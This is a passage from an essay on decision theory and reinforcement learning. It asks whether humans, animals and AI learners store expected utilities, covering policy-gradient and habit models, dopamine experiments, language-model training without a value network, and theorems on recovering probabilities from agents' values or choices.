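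The distortion model reproduced how often people chose the better option overall, but it also predicted that a difference in probability would influence them more when the offers were larger, and their choices showed no such effect. The prediction follows from multiplying probabilities by offers. Suppose the machines have chances of 0.8 and 0.2 and make the same offer. At 2 euros each, their expected payments differ by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 euros. At 10 euros each, they differ by 6 euros. Distorting the numbers before multiplying them doesn't remove this prediction. Adding learned values to the distortion model didn't fix the mismatch with people's choices.

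The mixture model gives each machine the score

(1 − ω) · v + ω · B

where B is the belief that this machine is the better payer, and v is its share of the two machines' combined value. When the machines have equal values, each has a v of 0.5 however large the values are, so the model has no reason to give probability more influence when more money is at stake.

For one value of ω, this adding would be equivalent to multiplying each machine's share by its chance of paying. The two shares add up to 1, and so do the two chances, which means that

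P₁v₁ − P₂v₂ = ½[(P₁ − P₂) + (v₁ − v₂)]

Because the machines pay 80 and 20 per cent of the time, P₁ − P₂ is 0.6 × (B₁ − B₂). The weights on beliefs and shares are therefore in the ratio 0.6 to 1, which gives ω = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The participants' average ω was 0.69, so they gave beliefs more weight than the calculated value and tended to prefer the safer machine as a result.

The following example shows how this can reverse a choice. For simplicity, it assumes that v depends only on the current offers and that utility is proportional to money.

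| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is the better payer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of paying | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Offer | €3 | €9 |
| Expected payment | €1.86 | €3.42 |
| Share of the combined offers | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mixture score with ω = 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The optimal model chooses machine 2, while the mixture model chooses machine 1. Across the experiment, the mixture model fitted people's choices better than the optimal and distortion models, even after a penalty for complexity. It did so using undistorted beliefs, so the participants seem to have tracked the better-paying machine well but departed from expected utility when they used those beliefs to choose.

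Brain scans gave similar results. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected beliefs about which machine was the better payer. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex reflected the reward shares. It also varied as the researchers expected it would if this area added beliefs and shares to reach a choice.

Stored values also influenced these choices. In the fitted model, values learned from past rewards made up 80 per cent of the reward measure, and the current offer made up 20 per cent. But models that learned each machine's chance of paying directly from rewards, instead of inferring which machine was more likely to pay, fitted much worse. The participants had at most 2.5 seconds for each choice and never more than about 11 euros at stake, so people might multiply beliefs by rewards when they have more time or more to lose.

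## Could a learner do without stored values altogether?

The learners described so far all store some measure of how good an action or a state is. A learner could instead store only how strongly it tends to take each action, and adjust those tendencies after seeing what happens. It would then choose without using probabilities, utilities or their product. If brains work like this, they don't even store expected utilities.

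### Learning tendencies directly

Policy-gradient learning adjusts a policy directly so as to raise the average reward. Suppose lever A pays 5 coins with probability 0.3 and lever B pays 5 coins with probability 0.6, so they are worth 1.5 and 3 coins per pull. The learner stores a strength for each lever, h(A) and h(B), and converts the strengths into chances of pulling:

π(A) = e^h(A) / (e^h(A) + e^h(B))
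π(B) = 1 − π(A)

Equal strengths give each lever a chance of one half. The average payoff per pull is

J = 1.5 · π(A) + 3 · π(B)

By calculus, raising h(B) slightly raises J at a rate of π(A) · π(B) · (3 − 1.5). The learner can't calculate this rate, because it doesn't know the 3 or the 1.5, but it can follow the rate on average with a simple rule. After each pull, it raises the strength of the lever it pulled by

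α · r · π(other lever)

and lowers the other lever's strength by the same amount, where r is the payoff and α is the learning rate. To see why this works, consider what happens to h(B). The learner pulls B with probability π(B), which raises h(B) by α · 3 · π(A) on average. It pulls A with probability π(A), which lowers h(B) by α · 1.5 · π(B) on average. The total is α · π(A) · π(B) · (3 − 1.5), which is the rate above multiplied by α.

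Here are two steps with α at 0.1:

| | h(A) | h(B) | Chance of pulling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pulls B and wins 5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Then pulls A and wins 5 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.47 |

The second win has more effect than the first because the learner was less likely to pull A. The learner now slightly prefers the worse lever. Over many pulls, though, B wins more often. A learner that followed the average change exactly would have strengths of about −1.6 for A and 1.6 for B after 100 pulls. After 1,000 pulls, the strengths would be about −2.8 and 2.8, and it would pull B 99.7 per cent of the time.

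These strengths are not expected utilities. They never settle at 1.5 and 3, and A's strength is negative although A pays out coins. The levers' payouts affect the average change in the strengths only through their difference, so levers worth 101.5 and 103 coins would produce the same average change, though with much more noise.

With this rule a loss changes nothing, because r is 0. Most versions therefore subtract a baseline from the payoff. With a baseline of 2.25, a win counts as 2.75 and a loss as −2.25, so a loss lowers the strength of the lever that produced it. The baseline doesn't alter the average change, because its effects on pulls of A and pulls of B cancel out, but a good baseline makes learning less erratic. The usual baseline is the reward the learner typically gets in its present state, which is a value. An actor-critic learner stores this value (the critic) as well as the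 strengths (the actor).

### Does value return during learning?

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review findings about behaviour and the brain that they think policy-gradient models explain more simply than models that compare learned values. They call policy-gradient models a "lightweight and compelling alternative".

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such models can act without values, but still need a measure of how successful each action was in order to learn. This need is easy to miss in the case of two levers, because the reward comes immediately. In the earlier example, pressing the button in the hall was worth 1.35, because it sometimes opened the door to a lever that could pay 10 coins. Suppose the learner could instead take 1 coin in the hall and leave. If it adjusted its strengths using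 only immediate rewards, it would learn to take the coin, because pressing the button never yields a reward by itself.

The learner has to use the later rewards as well. In general, the best direction in which to change a policy is

the average of Q(s, a) × (the direction that makes action a more likely in state s)

where Q is the Q-value under the present policy. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, doesn't store Q-values. It waits until the run is over and puts the observed return in place of Q. If the learner presses the button, reaches the lever and wins, it strengthens pressing in proportion to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and then discards the 9. Fox and Loewenstein describe this as a "volatile" representation of value. A learner that stores Q-values has a volatile policy in the same sense, because it works out what to do from the values each time.

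Their argument shows that policy-gradient learning needs to evaluate outcomes, but they concede that a learner needn't keep values from one run to the next or consult them when it acts. The 9 isn't an expected utility either. Pressing the button returns 9 or nothing, and the expected return of 1.35 appears nowhere in the learner. The learner averages over outcomes by making many small changes to the strengths. So the method needs a utility for what actually happened, as Q-learning does, but not a stored expected utility.

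Some variants never represent even the return of a whole run as a number. The learner keeps a fading record of its recent actions, called an eligibility trace, and strengthens everything in it whenever a reward arrives. Fox and Loewenstein reply that one can still obtain a value by mathematically transforming the trace, much as one can from a table of expected visits. But the learner needn't use a value just because it can be decoded.

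They also question whether policy-gradient models are simpler. Such a model may have fewer parameters to fit, but a REINFORCE learner has to store the whole run until it ends, whereas a temporal-difference learner can update after each step and then discard it. But the REINFORCE learner can evaluate a run as a whole, even when its worth isn't a sum of separate rewards. For instance, it could take the utility of the total reward without first dividing it among the steps.

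### Mice learning to collect a drink

Some evidence for direct policy learning comes from the kind of experiment that made dopamine famous. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023), nine thirsty mice with no previous training heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended. The water came whatever they did, but over about 800 trials they learned to collect it faster, both by preparing during the wait and by reacting more quickly when it arrived.

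The researchers fitted a value-learning model and a REINFORCE-type policy model, with the same number of free parameters, to each mouse's behaviour, and the policy model fitted better. They then built a more detailed model in which dopamine sets how much the animal learns from a trial, instead of signalling a prediction error (whether the trial went better or worse than expected). When they made the model's dopamine-like signal carry the prediction error instead, its final performance was much worse. In the real mice, the size of the early dopamine response to water was strongly correlated with how long they eventually took to collect it (0.81), but unrelated to their later dopamine response to the tone, which on the usual account reflects the tone's learned value.

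The study used only nine mice, and its task offered no choice between rewards, so it couldn't show how mice would compare two options. The detailed model also learns from the difference between the mouse's performance and a signal related to expected performance. That signal serves as a baseline, so learning still involves something like an expectation, though not a stored expected utility of an action.

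### Habits from repetition

Policy-gradient learners respond to rewards. A more radical proposal is that some behaviour becomes stronger just because the animal has repeated it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, model a habit with an update that contains no reward:

H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken
H ← H + α(0 − H) for the other actions

If a learner chooses the same action ten times in a row at a learning rate of 0.1, the action's strength rises from 0 to 0.65, whether the choices lead to food or to nothing. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same kind of rule and notes that it implies habits should grow quickly at first and then level off, which matches how people report their own habits developing.

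This rule explains why a well-trained rat keeps pressing a lever after devaluation, and why people and animals tend to repeat choices regardless of the result. It is therefore an alternative to the stored-value explanation of overtrained behaviour, one in which the rat has no outdated value estimate.

But something else must first make the rat press. An animal with only the habit rule would repeat whatever it happened to do. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The simulated animal chooses by a weighted combination of a goal-directed system, which calculates values, and a habit system. The goal-directed system soon detects the swap, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the animal has been choosing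 B for a long time. If the habit learning rate were 0.01 and A's strength had reached 1, for example, B would overtake A after 69 consecutive choices of B.

Miller and colleagues keep values in their account of the brain. They propose that both model-free and model-based values belong to the goal-directed system, and that habits are a separate mechanism that copies its choices.

### Do people learn by averaging rewards?

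In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) looked for value averaging in people, using a task where it should be visible. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. In six of them, people saw two to six pictures per block and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each picture. The feedback was always truthful, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times.

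People can remember what happened last time when there are only two or three pictures, but working memory can't hold everything when there are six, so a slower process should have more influence. Collins could test whether this process learns from mistakes because each picture had two wrong keys. If it does, people who make an error should tend to choose the wrong key they have tried less often.

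Suppose the correct key for a picture is 2, and someone has wrongly pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. The table shows what two slow learners would have stored, if every key starts at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1:

| | Key 1 (three errors) | Key 3 (one error) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages rewards | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Strengthens whatever it does | 0.51 | 0.40 |

If this person makes another mistake, the first learner would lean towards key 3 and the second towards key 1, the mistake it has made more often.

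People avoided their earlier errors when there were few pictures, but with six pictures this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. Late in learning, people in two of the six datasets even preferred errors they had already repeated. Models that combined working memory with averaged rewards couldn't reproduce this, even when Collins let the averaging process ignore losses altogether. The best model in all six datasets combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened a response by the same rule whether it was right or wrong. A similar model was also the best in the seventh dataset, where 34 people received feedback that was accurate only 92 or 77 per cent of the time.

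The slow process can look like value learning because working memory guides it. In simulations of a choice between two options, the slow process alone performed at chance. When half of the choices were based on a simple memory of each option's last result, the learner chose the better option more often, and the slow process came to favour it.

These results count against slow averaging of rewards in this kind of task, but they don't show that people learn without anything like values. In Collins's model, working memory stores a number for each pairing of picture and key that moves towards 1 after a correct response and towards 0 after a wrong one. When feedback is always truthful, that number is the expected reward for as long as the person remembers it. In the version with unreliable feedback, the memory component could average over several trials, and Collins says that it approximates working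 memory with a computation like reinforcement learning, plus forgetting. So the model still has learned values, in a small store that fades quickly. Collins also tried adding a third process that averages values. It didn't improve the fit, but the larger model could reproduce the pattern of errors, so she doesn't rule out such a process.

Her task used only "correct" and "incorrect", which gives people little reason to track amounts. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* analyses a task in which people chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. An AI system found a program that describes their choices. In this program, the latest payoff completely replaces the old value of the chosen option, as in working memory, while the values of the other three options drift towards a running average of recent rewards. This too differs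 greatly from keeping a separate running average for each option, but the program still stores values.

Other research suggests that slow learning from rewards can be hard to switch off. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* discusses experiments in which people credit a reward to the location or movement of their choice, although they know that neither predicts it. A process that only counted repetitions could not do this, because it would respond the same way to a win and a loss.

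### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The habit rule needs a signal equal to 1 − H, which is how unexpected an action was given the situation. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report that some dopamine carries this signal. In their experiment, mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of overlapping tones, and earned a reward for going to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high.

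In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at its rear, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and it barely responded to rewards. Several tests suggested that it tracked unexpected actions and not simply movement:

- It shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning.
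- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same kind of sound.
- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mouse made a familiar movement in response.
- It didn't change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

The researchers then used light to release dopamine in this area while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice that had been paired with the light. They weren't more likely to make it during the trials with the light, so the dopamine seemed to reinforce the choice rather than trigger it. Releasing dopamine there when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect.

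Destroying the tail of the striatum before training made 11 mice learn more slowly than 10 controls and reach a lower peak performance. Destroying only its dopamine supply had similar effects. But silencing cells in this area early in training did not change the mice's choices. Silencing had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that another system finds the rewarded response and the tail of the striatum gradually takes over producing it.

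Greenstreet and colleagues built a model with two systems, a value-free one that learned only from action prediction errors and one that learned from reward prediction errors. The value-free system never learned the task by itself, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. The reward-trained system could learn alone, and the two together learned faster. For the value-free system to take over, the researchers had to assume that the reward-trained responses fade once rewards become predictable. Even then, the model stored how much reward to expect.

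The same area responds to threats such as loud noises, and researchers in other laboratories think dopamine there encodes errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues found threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. If their account is right, a trained mouse can choose correctly without using an expected utility, although it needed rewards to learn the response.

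### Training language models without a value network

Artificial learners show more clearly what is possible, because engineers know what these systems store. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A reward usually arrives only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. In proximal policy optimisation, a standard method, a second network learns to predict the reward from the unfinished text, and its predictions serve as the baseline. This value network is often about as large as the language model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

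Group-relative policy optimisation, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. The language model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's score is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes every token in an answer more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on how far the model can move at once. With eight answers per question, the scores are:

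| Correct answers | Average reward | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The average reward of 0.125 is an estimate of the question's value under the current policy, so Fox and Loewenstein's point holds here too. But the algorithm calculates this average from the sampled answers each time and discards it after the update. It stores no table or network of values, and the finished language model has no separate component that predicts reward. The model's activity might still contain such a prediction, just as networks trained only to predict reward came to contain something like beliefs.

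Without a value network, every token in an answer gets the same score, so rewarding a correct answer that contains a mistaken step makes that step more likely too. A good value network could show that the mistake had lowered the chance of success.

DeepSeek used the method to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and other developers of open-weight models have since used it or variants of it. But in 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported that VAPO, which uses a value network, did better on competition mathematics than comparable methods without one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they trained their current models with a value network.

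## Can probabilities and utilities be recovered from learned values or choices?

In the first section's example, an observer could recover the chance of rain from a cabinet's printed card because the card listed two options with the same prize, one certain and one dependent on rain. A learner trained on a single task may not store values for such a pair. An observer can sometimes still separate the probabilities from the utilities, but only with values for several rewards or some knowledge of the learner's utilities.

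### One task is not enough

The Q-values of the best policy satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, b)]

where r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and E stands for the average over the possible next states s′. Suppose an observer knows the Q-values and the discount factor, but neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. She can choose any transition probabilities she likes and set

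r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, b)]

The equation then holds by construction. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the Q-values she started with are the correct ones for the world she has invented.

In the earlier example, a button in a hall sometimes opened the door to a lever room worth 3 and otherwise led to an empty room worth 0. With γ at 0.9, pressing the button was worth 1.35. All of these worlds produce that value:

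| Chance of reaching the lever room | Discounted value of what follows | Reward for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.43 | −1.08 |

The Q-values are therefore the same for a free button that works half the time and for one that costs 1.08 coins to press and works 90% of the time.

If the observer knows that pressing the button brings no immediate reward or penalty, she can solve 0.9 × p × 3 = 1.35 to get p = 0.5. But this works only because the button can lead to just two rooms. If there were also a third room worth 1.5, a button that always led there would be worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 too. With a hundred possible next states, she has only one equation per action to find 99 unknown probabilities.

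### Values for several rewards

Other tasks in the same world can supply the missing equations. Suppose that each day is either dry or wet, and that a learner has values for two games. The first pays 1 coin on every dry day and the second pays 1 coin on every wet day, starting with today. With γ at 0.5, the values are:

| | Coins for dry days | Coins for wet days |
|---|---|---|
| Today is dry | 1.875 | 0.125 |
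| Today is wet | 0.625 | 1.375 |

Each entry is an expected discounted number of visits to one kind of day, so the table is the successor representation M. Since M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P is the table of transition probabilities, the observer can work backwards:

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

For these values,

M⁻¹ = [[0.55, −0.05], [−0.25, 0.75]]
I − M⁻¹ = [[0.45, 0.05], [0.25, 0.25]]
P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]]

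So a dry day follows a dry day 90 per cent of the time, and dry and wet days are equally likely after a wet day. As a check, the first entry in the table is 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1.875 + 0.1 × 0.625) = 1.875.

The observer must know the rewards and the discount factor, and the formula assumes that the learner follows the same policy in both games. With a hundred states, 99 sufficiently different rewards are enough, because each row of probabilities adds up to 1. If the learner has a different best policy for each reward, the observer can instead put the learner's Q-values into the equation for the best policy and solve for each action's transition probabilities. This works if the values differ enough between tasks.

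Learned values are rarely exact, and small errors in them can cause larger errors in the probabilities. If the first entry were 1.80 instead of 1.875, the same equation would give a 0.83 chance that a dry day follows a dry day.

A learner with values for enough rewards therefore has all the information that a model of the world would contain. An observer can recover the probabilities by inverting the table of values, but the learner may only ever look up the largest value for the game it is playing.

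### Reading probabilities from actions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can recover transition probabilities from an agent's actions, without seeing its learned values, if the agent is good at a wide enough range of goals.

A goal in their theorem is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen eventually and then turning on the dishwasher at once. It can also offer several sequences, any one of which counts as success. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem has four main assumptions:

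- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, and doesn't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

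The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works or how anyone trained it, and its preferences needn't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's or Savage's conditions. An observer who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the depth n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds at a depth of 901 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 could be almost 0.005, nearly five times P, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event.

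The extraction method resembles Ramsey's use of lotteries to measure utility, except that the observer already knows what the agent wants and is trying to find a probability. Suppose that lever A wins with probability 0.3. The observer sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then pull lever A 20 times and win at most k times
- press a blue button, then pull lever A 20 times and win more than k times

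The agent must commit with its first action. The observer repeats the question with higher values of k and notes when the agent switches buttons.

| k | Chance of at most k wins | Chance of more than k wins | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | Blue |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | Red |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Red |

A perfect agent changes to red at 6, the median number of wins, so the observer estimates the probability as 6/20 = 0.3. An imperfect agent may change slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.3, for example, it could change at 5, which would give an estimate of 0.25. More pulls give a more precise estimate, so the error shrinks as the depth increases.

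### Why one-step agents reveal nothing

This method fails if the agent must achieve every goal in the next state. Its first action then determines the outcome, so that action can't also show which outcome the agent expects. An agent that wants to win will choose a lever that wins with probability 0.6 over one that wins with probability 0.3, but it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01.

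Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the outcome of its next action, its choices put no limits on any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. They imagine a world in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so whatever the agent does is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. This result applies to a walker who cares only about her next stroll and chooses the option more likely to keep her comfortable. The main theorem also doesn't cover an agent trained for one fixed reward, because the observer can't give it new goals.

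The researchers tested the method in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities using a simplified version of the method. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The estimates were fairly accurate even though the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents, since each failed completely at some goals.

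However, these agents were model-based. Each had learned a table of transition probabilities and used it to plan, and the method recovered that table without looking inside the agent. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent designed to learn one. It doesn't test whether a model-free learner would become competent enough at many goals to contain a model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is correct if an agent counts as having a model whenever someone could calculate the transition probabilities from its policy. But they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorem would also apply to a machine that looked up the right action for every goal and every history in an enormous table, although the machine would never multiply a probability by a utility.

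The theorem also assumes part of the separation between probabilities and utilities. The agent receives its goal as an input, separate from what it has learned about the world, and the observer can change that goal at will. An animal that has learned one set of values from one kind of reward has no such input for an observer to change.

### Agents that flip coins

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate at every k, and we could learn nothing about the lever from its choices.

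Below that limit, the observer looks for the point at which red becomes the more likely choice. If the goal involves m attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

A goal with 50 attempts has a depth of 101. With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the maximum error is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to recover probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomise. The observer can ask it to choose between a run of wins and a run of losses. With lever A, a single win has a probability of 0.3, three losses in a row have a probability of 0.34, and four have a probability of 0.24. A perfect agent would therefore try for three losses rather than one win, but for one win rather than four losses. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the chance of a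 win is between 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

The extension to agents that can't see their state is harder to interpret. The theorem still formally holds, even for an agent that sees the same thing everywhere. But the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Such an agent needs to know the transition probability only to choose its first action. After that it can move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach every state. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, even a perfect agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities.

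### Trading probability against utility

In these theorems, the observer knows the agent's goals and infers its probabilities. Decision theorists usually want to infer both goals and probabilities from an agent's preferences. Savage's theory has a close counterpart to the invented rewards for the button.

Let U(s, o) be the utility of outcome o in state s, and let P be the agent's probabilities. Choose any other probabilities P*, none of them zero, and set

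U*(s, o) = U(s, o) · P(s) / P*(s)

Then P*(s) · U*(s, o) equals P(s) · U(s, o) in every state, so every option has the same expected utility as before. For the walker with her umbrella, we can double the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 if we halve her utilities in the rain and multiply those in dry weather by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75:

| | No rain (0.4) | Rain (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 17.5 | 0 | 7 |
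| Take the umbrella | 14 | 4 | 8 |

Savage's theorem excludes the second description by assuming that an outcome is equally good in every state. Under this assumption, a comfortable stroll with an umbrella can't be worth 14 in dry weather and 4 in the rain. Savage's probabilities are unique only because of this assumption, which Meacham and Weisberg think is probably false of people. Suppose a football fan thinks her team has an even chance of winning, but would enjoy prize money twice as much after a win as after a loss. She would bet as though the chance of winning were 2/3, and an observer who assumed that she valued money equally in both cases would conclude that she believed the chance was 2/3.

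We could treat money after a win and money after a loss as different outcomes. But Savage's theorem also requires her to have preferences about options that produce any outcome in any state, such as one that gives her money after a win in a state where her team has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics consider these nonsensical options the main problem with his result.

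The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided them by assigning both probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The utility of "I leave the umbrella" is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if she leaves it. In his theory, however, the observer can trade probability against utility even without letting the utility of an outcome vary between states. If P and U fit an agent's preferences, so do

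P*(X) = P(X) · (c · U(X) + d)
U*(X) = (a · U(X) + b) / (c · U(X) + d)

for every proposition X with positive probability. The four numbers must satisfy ad − bc > 0, c · U(X) + d must be positive for every such X, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the walker is equally likely to leave or take the umbrella. Setting a to 1.25, b to 0, c to 0.1 and d to 0.25 gives:

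| | P | U | P* | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it, no rain | 0.35 | 10 | 0.4375 | 10 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| Takes it, no rain | 0.35 | 8 | 0.3675 | 9.52 |
| Takes it, rain | 0.15 | 8 | 0.1575 | 9.52 |

In the first description, leaving the umbrella is worth 7 and taking it is worth 8. In the second, they are worth 9.21 and 9.52, so taking it is still worth more, and every other comparison also stays the same. But the chance of rain if she leaves the umbrella is 30 per cent in the first description and only 8 per cent in the second, where she still takes it because she hardly minds carrying it.

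The two descriptions also differ in which outcomes are more likely. In the first, she is as likely to take the umbrella and meet rain as to leave it and meet rain, but in the second, taking it and meeting rain is about four times as likely. A mere change of scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, would have kept the order the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any two different probability functions on the rich set of propositions in Jeffrey's theory must rank some propositions differently.

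An observer can get a unique answer by adding assumptions that the preferences alone don't provide. In the second description, rain is more likely if she takes the umbrella than if she leaves it, so an observer who assumes that umbrellas don't affect the weather can reject that description. The trade is also impossible if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because c · U(X) + d would be negative for some proposition unless c were 0.

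### Why separate beliefs from values?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, asks in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why we divide preferences into beliefs and values. He credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function. We can also mix the two probability functions until it is unclear which one represents beliefs.

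In the walker's table, for example, we can multiply each probability in the first column by its utility and divide by 7.5, the overall average utility. The results are 0.467, 0, 0.373 and 0.16, which add up to 1 and so form a second probability function. We can then rank any two options by dividing each option's probability under the second function by its probability under the first. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.467/0.5 = 0.93 and taking it scores 0.533/0.5 = 1.07. The column P* is a weighted average of the two functions, with weight 1/4 on the first and 3/4 on the second.

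Dai thinks the question matters because we are far more willing to judge beliefs right or wrong than values. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if its mistaken beliefs were corrected, while treating humanity's values with much more respect. If the same preferences can be divided into beliefs and values in several ways, the AI's conclusion about what humanity would want may depend on which division it uses.

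Dai thinks nobody understands the division between probabilities and utilities well enough to rule out that it is an accident of human evolution, though he doesn't claim that it is. He also asks why our preferences come close to satisfying the independence condition, without which they would have no expected-utility form to divide. A common answer is that someone who violates independence will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Dai doubts this because such exploitation seems to require circular preferences, and preferences can violate independence without being circular.

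Comments on the post suggest two practical reasons for the usual division between probabilities and utilities. An agent with a probability function and a utility function has to revise only the probabilities when it receives new evidence, whereas an agent with two probability functions has to revise both. People who start with similar beliefs can also share what they have learned by reporting their conclusions rather than all their evidence. These are plausible advantages, but neither shows that every capable agent must keep its beliefs separate from its utilities.

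Commenters also disagree about a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker. One thinks the dog has gained a belief that barking leads to pain and dislikes pain as much as before. Another replies that a weaker connection between the causes of barking and the bark would explain the change, and that such a connection is not clearly a belief or a value. The same dispute arises over model-free learning, and a devaluation experiment like the ones with rats could help settle it.

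### When the description fits but the mind differs

Even a unique pair of probability and utility functions might not describe the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg made this point earlier with their examples of the cash machine and the injured Sherlock Holmes. They also set out a dilemma for anyone who identifies Savage's functions with a person's beliefs and desires.

If this is a claim about psychology, the evidence is against it. People regularly violate the conditions of the theorem, and rival theories such as prospect theory predict their choices better. A defender could claim instead that the functions would describe our beliefs and desires if our preferences met the conditions, but people could come to meet them in many ways, including by combining their beliefs and desires according to some other rule. If the claim is instead true by definition, it isn't about belief and desire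 in the ordinary sense. The definition implies that most people have neither, since their preferences don't meet the conditions.

Meacham and Weisberg also give an example of degrees of belief that aren't probabilities but put propositions in the same order. They replace each probability p below 1 with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

Suppose a person stores a 0.3 chance of rain as −0.57 and a 0.7 chance of no rain as 1.33. She would make the same choices as an ordinary expected utility maximiser if she combined these figures with her utilities by a suitably different rule. Zynda replies that only the order of the figures is real, so both sets describe the same state of mind.

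Meacham and Weisberg object that the sizes matter too. You would hardly need to think before betting that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien, but you would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is one. A natural explanation is that your degrees of belief are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. A list of your final choices leaves out how long you took to make them. An observer who can also measure response times, or look inside the brain, may be able to reject descriptions that fit the choices equally well.

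### Working out your own reasons

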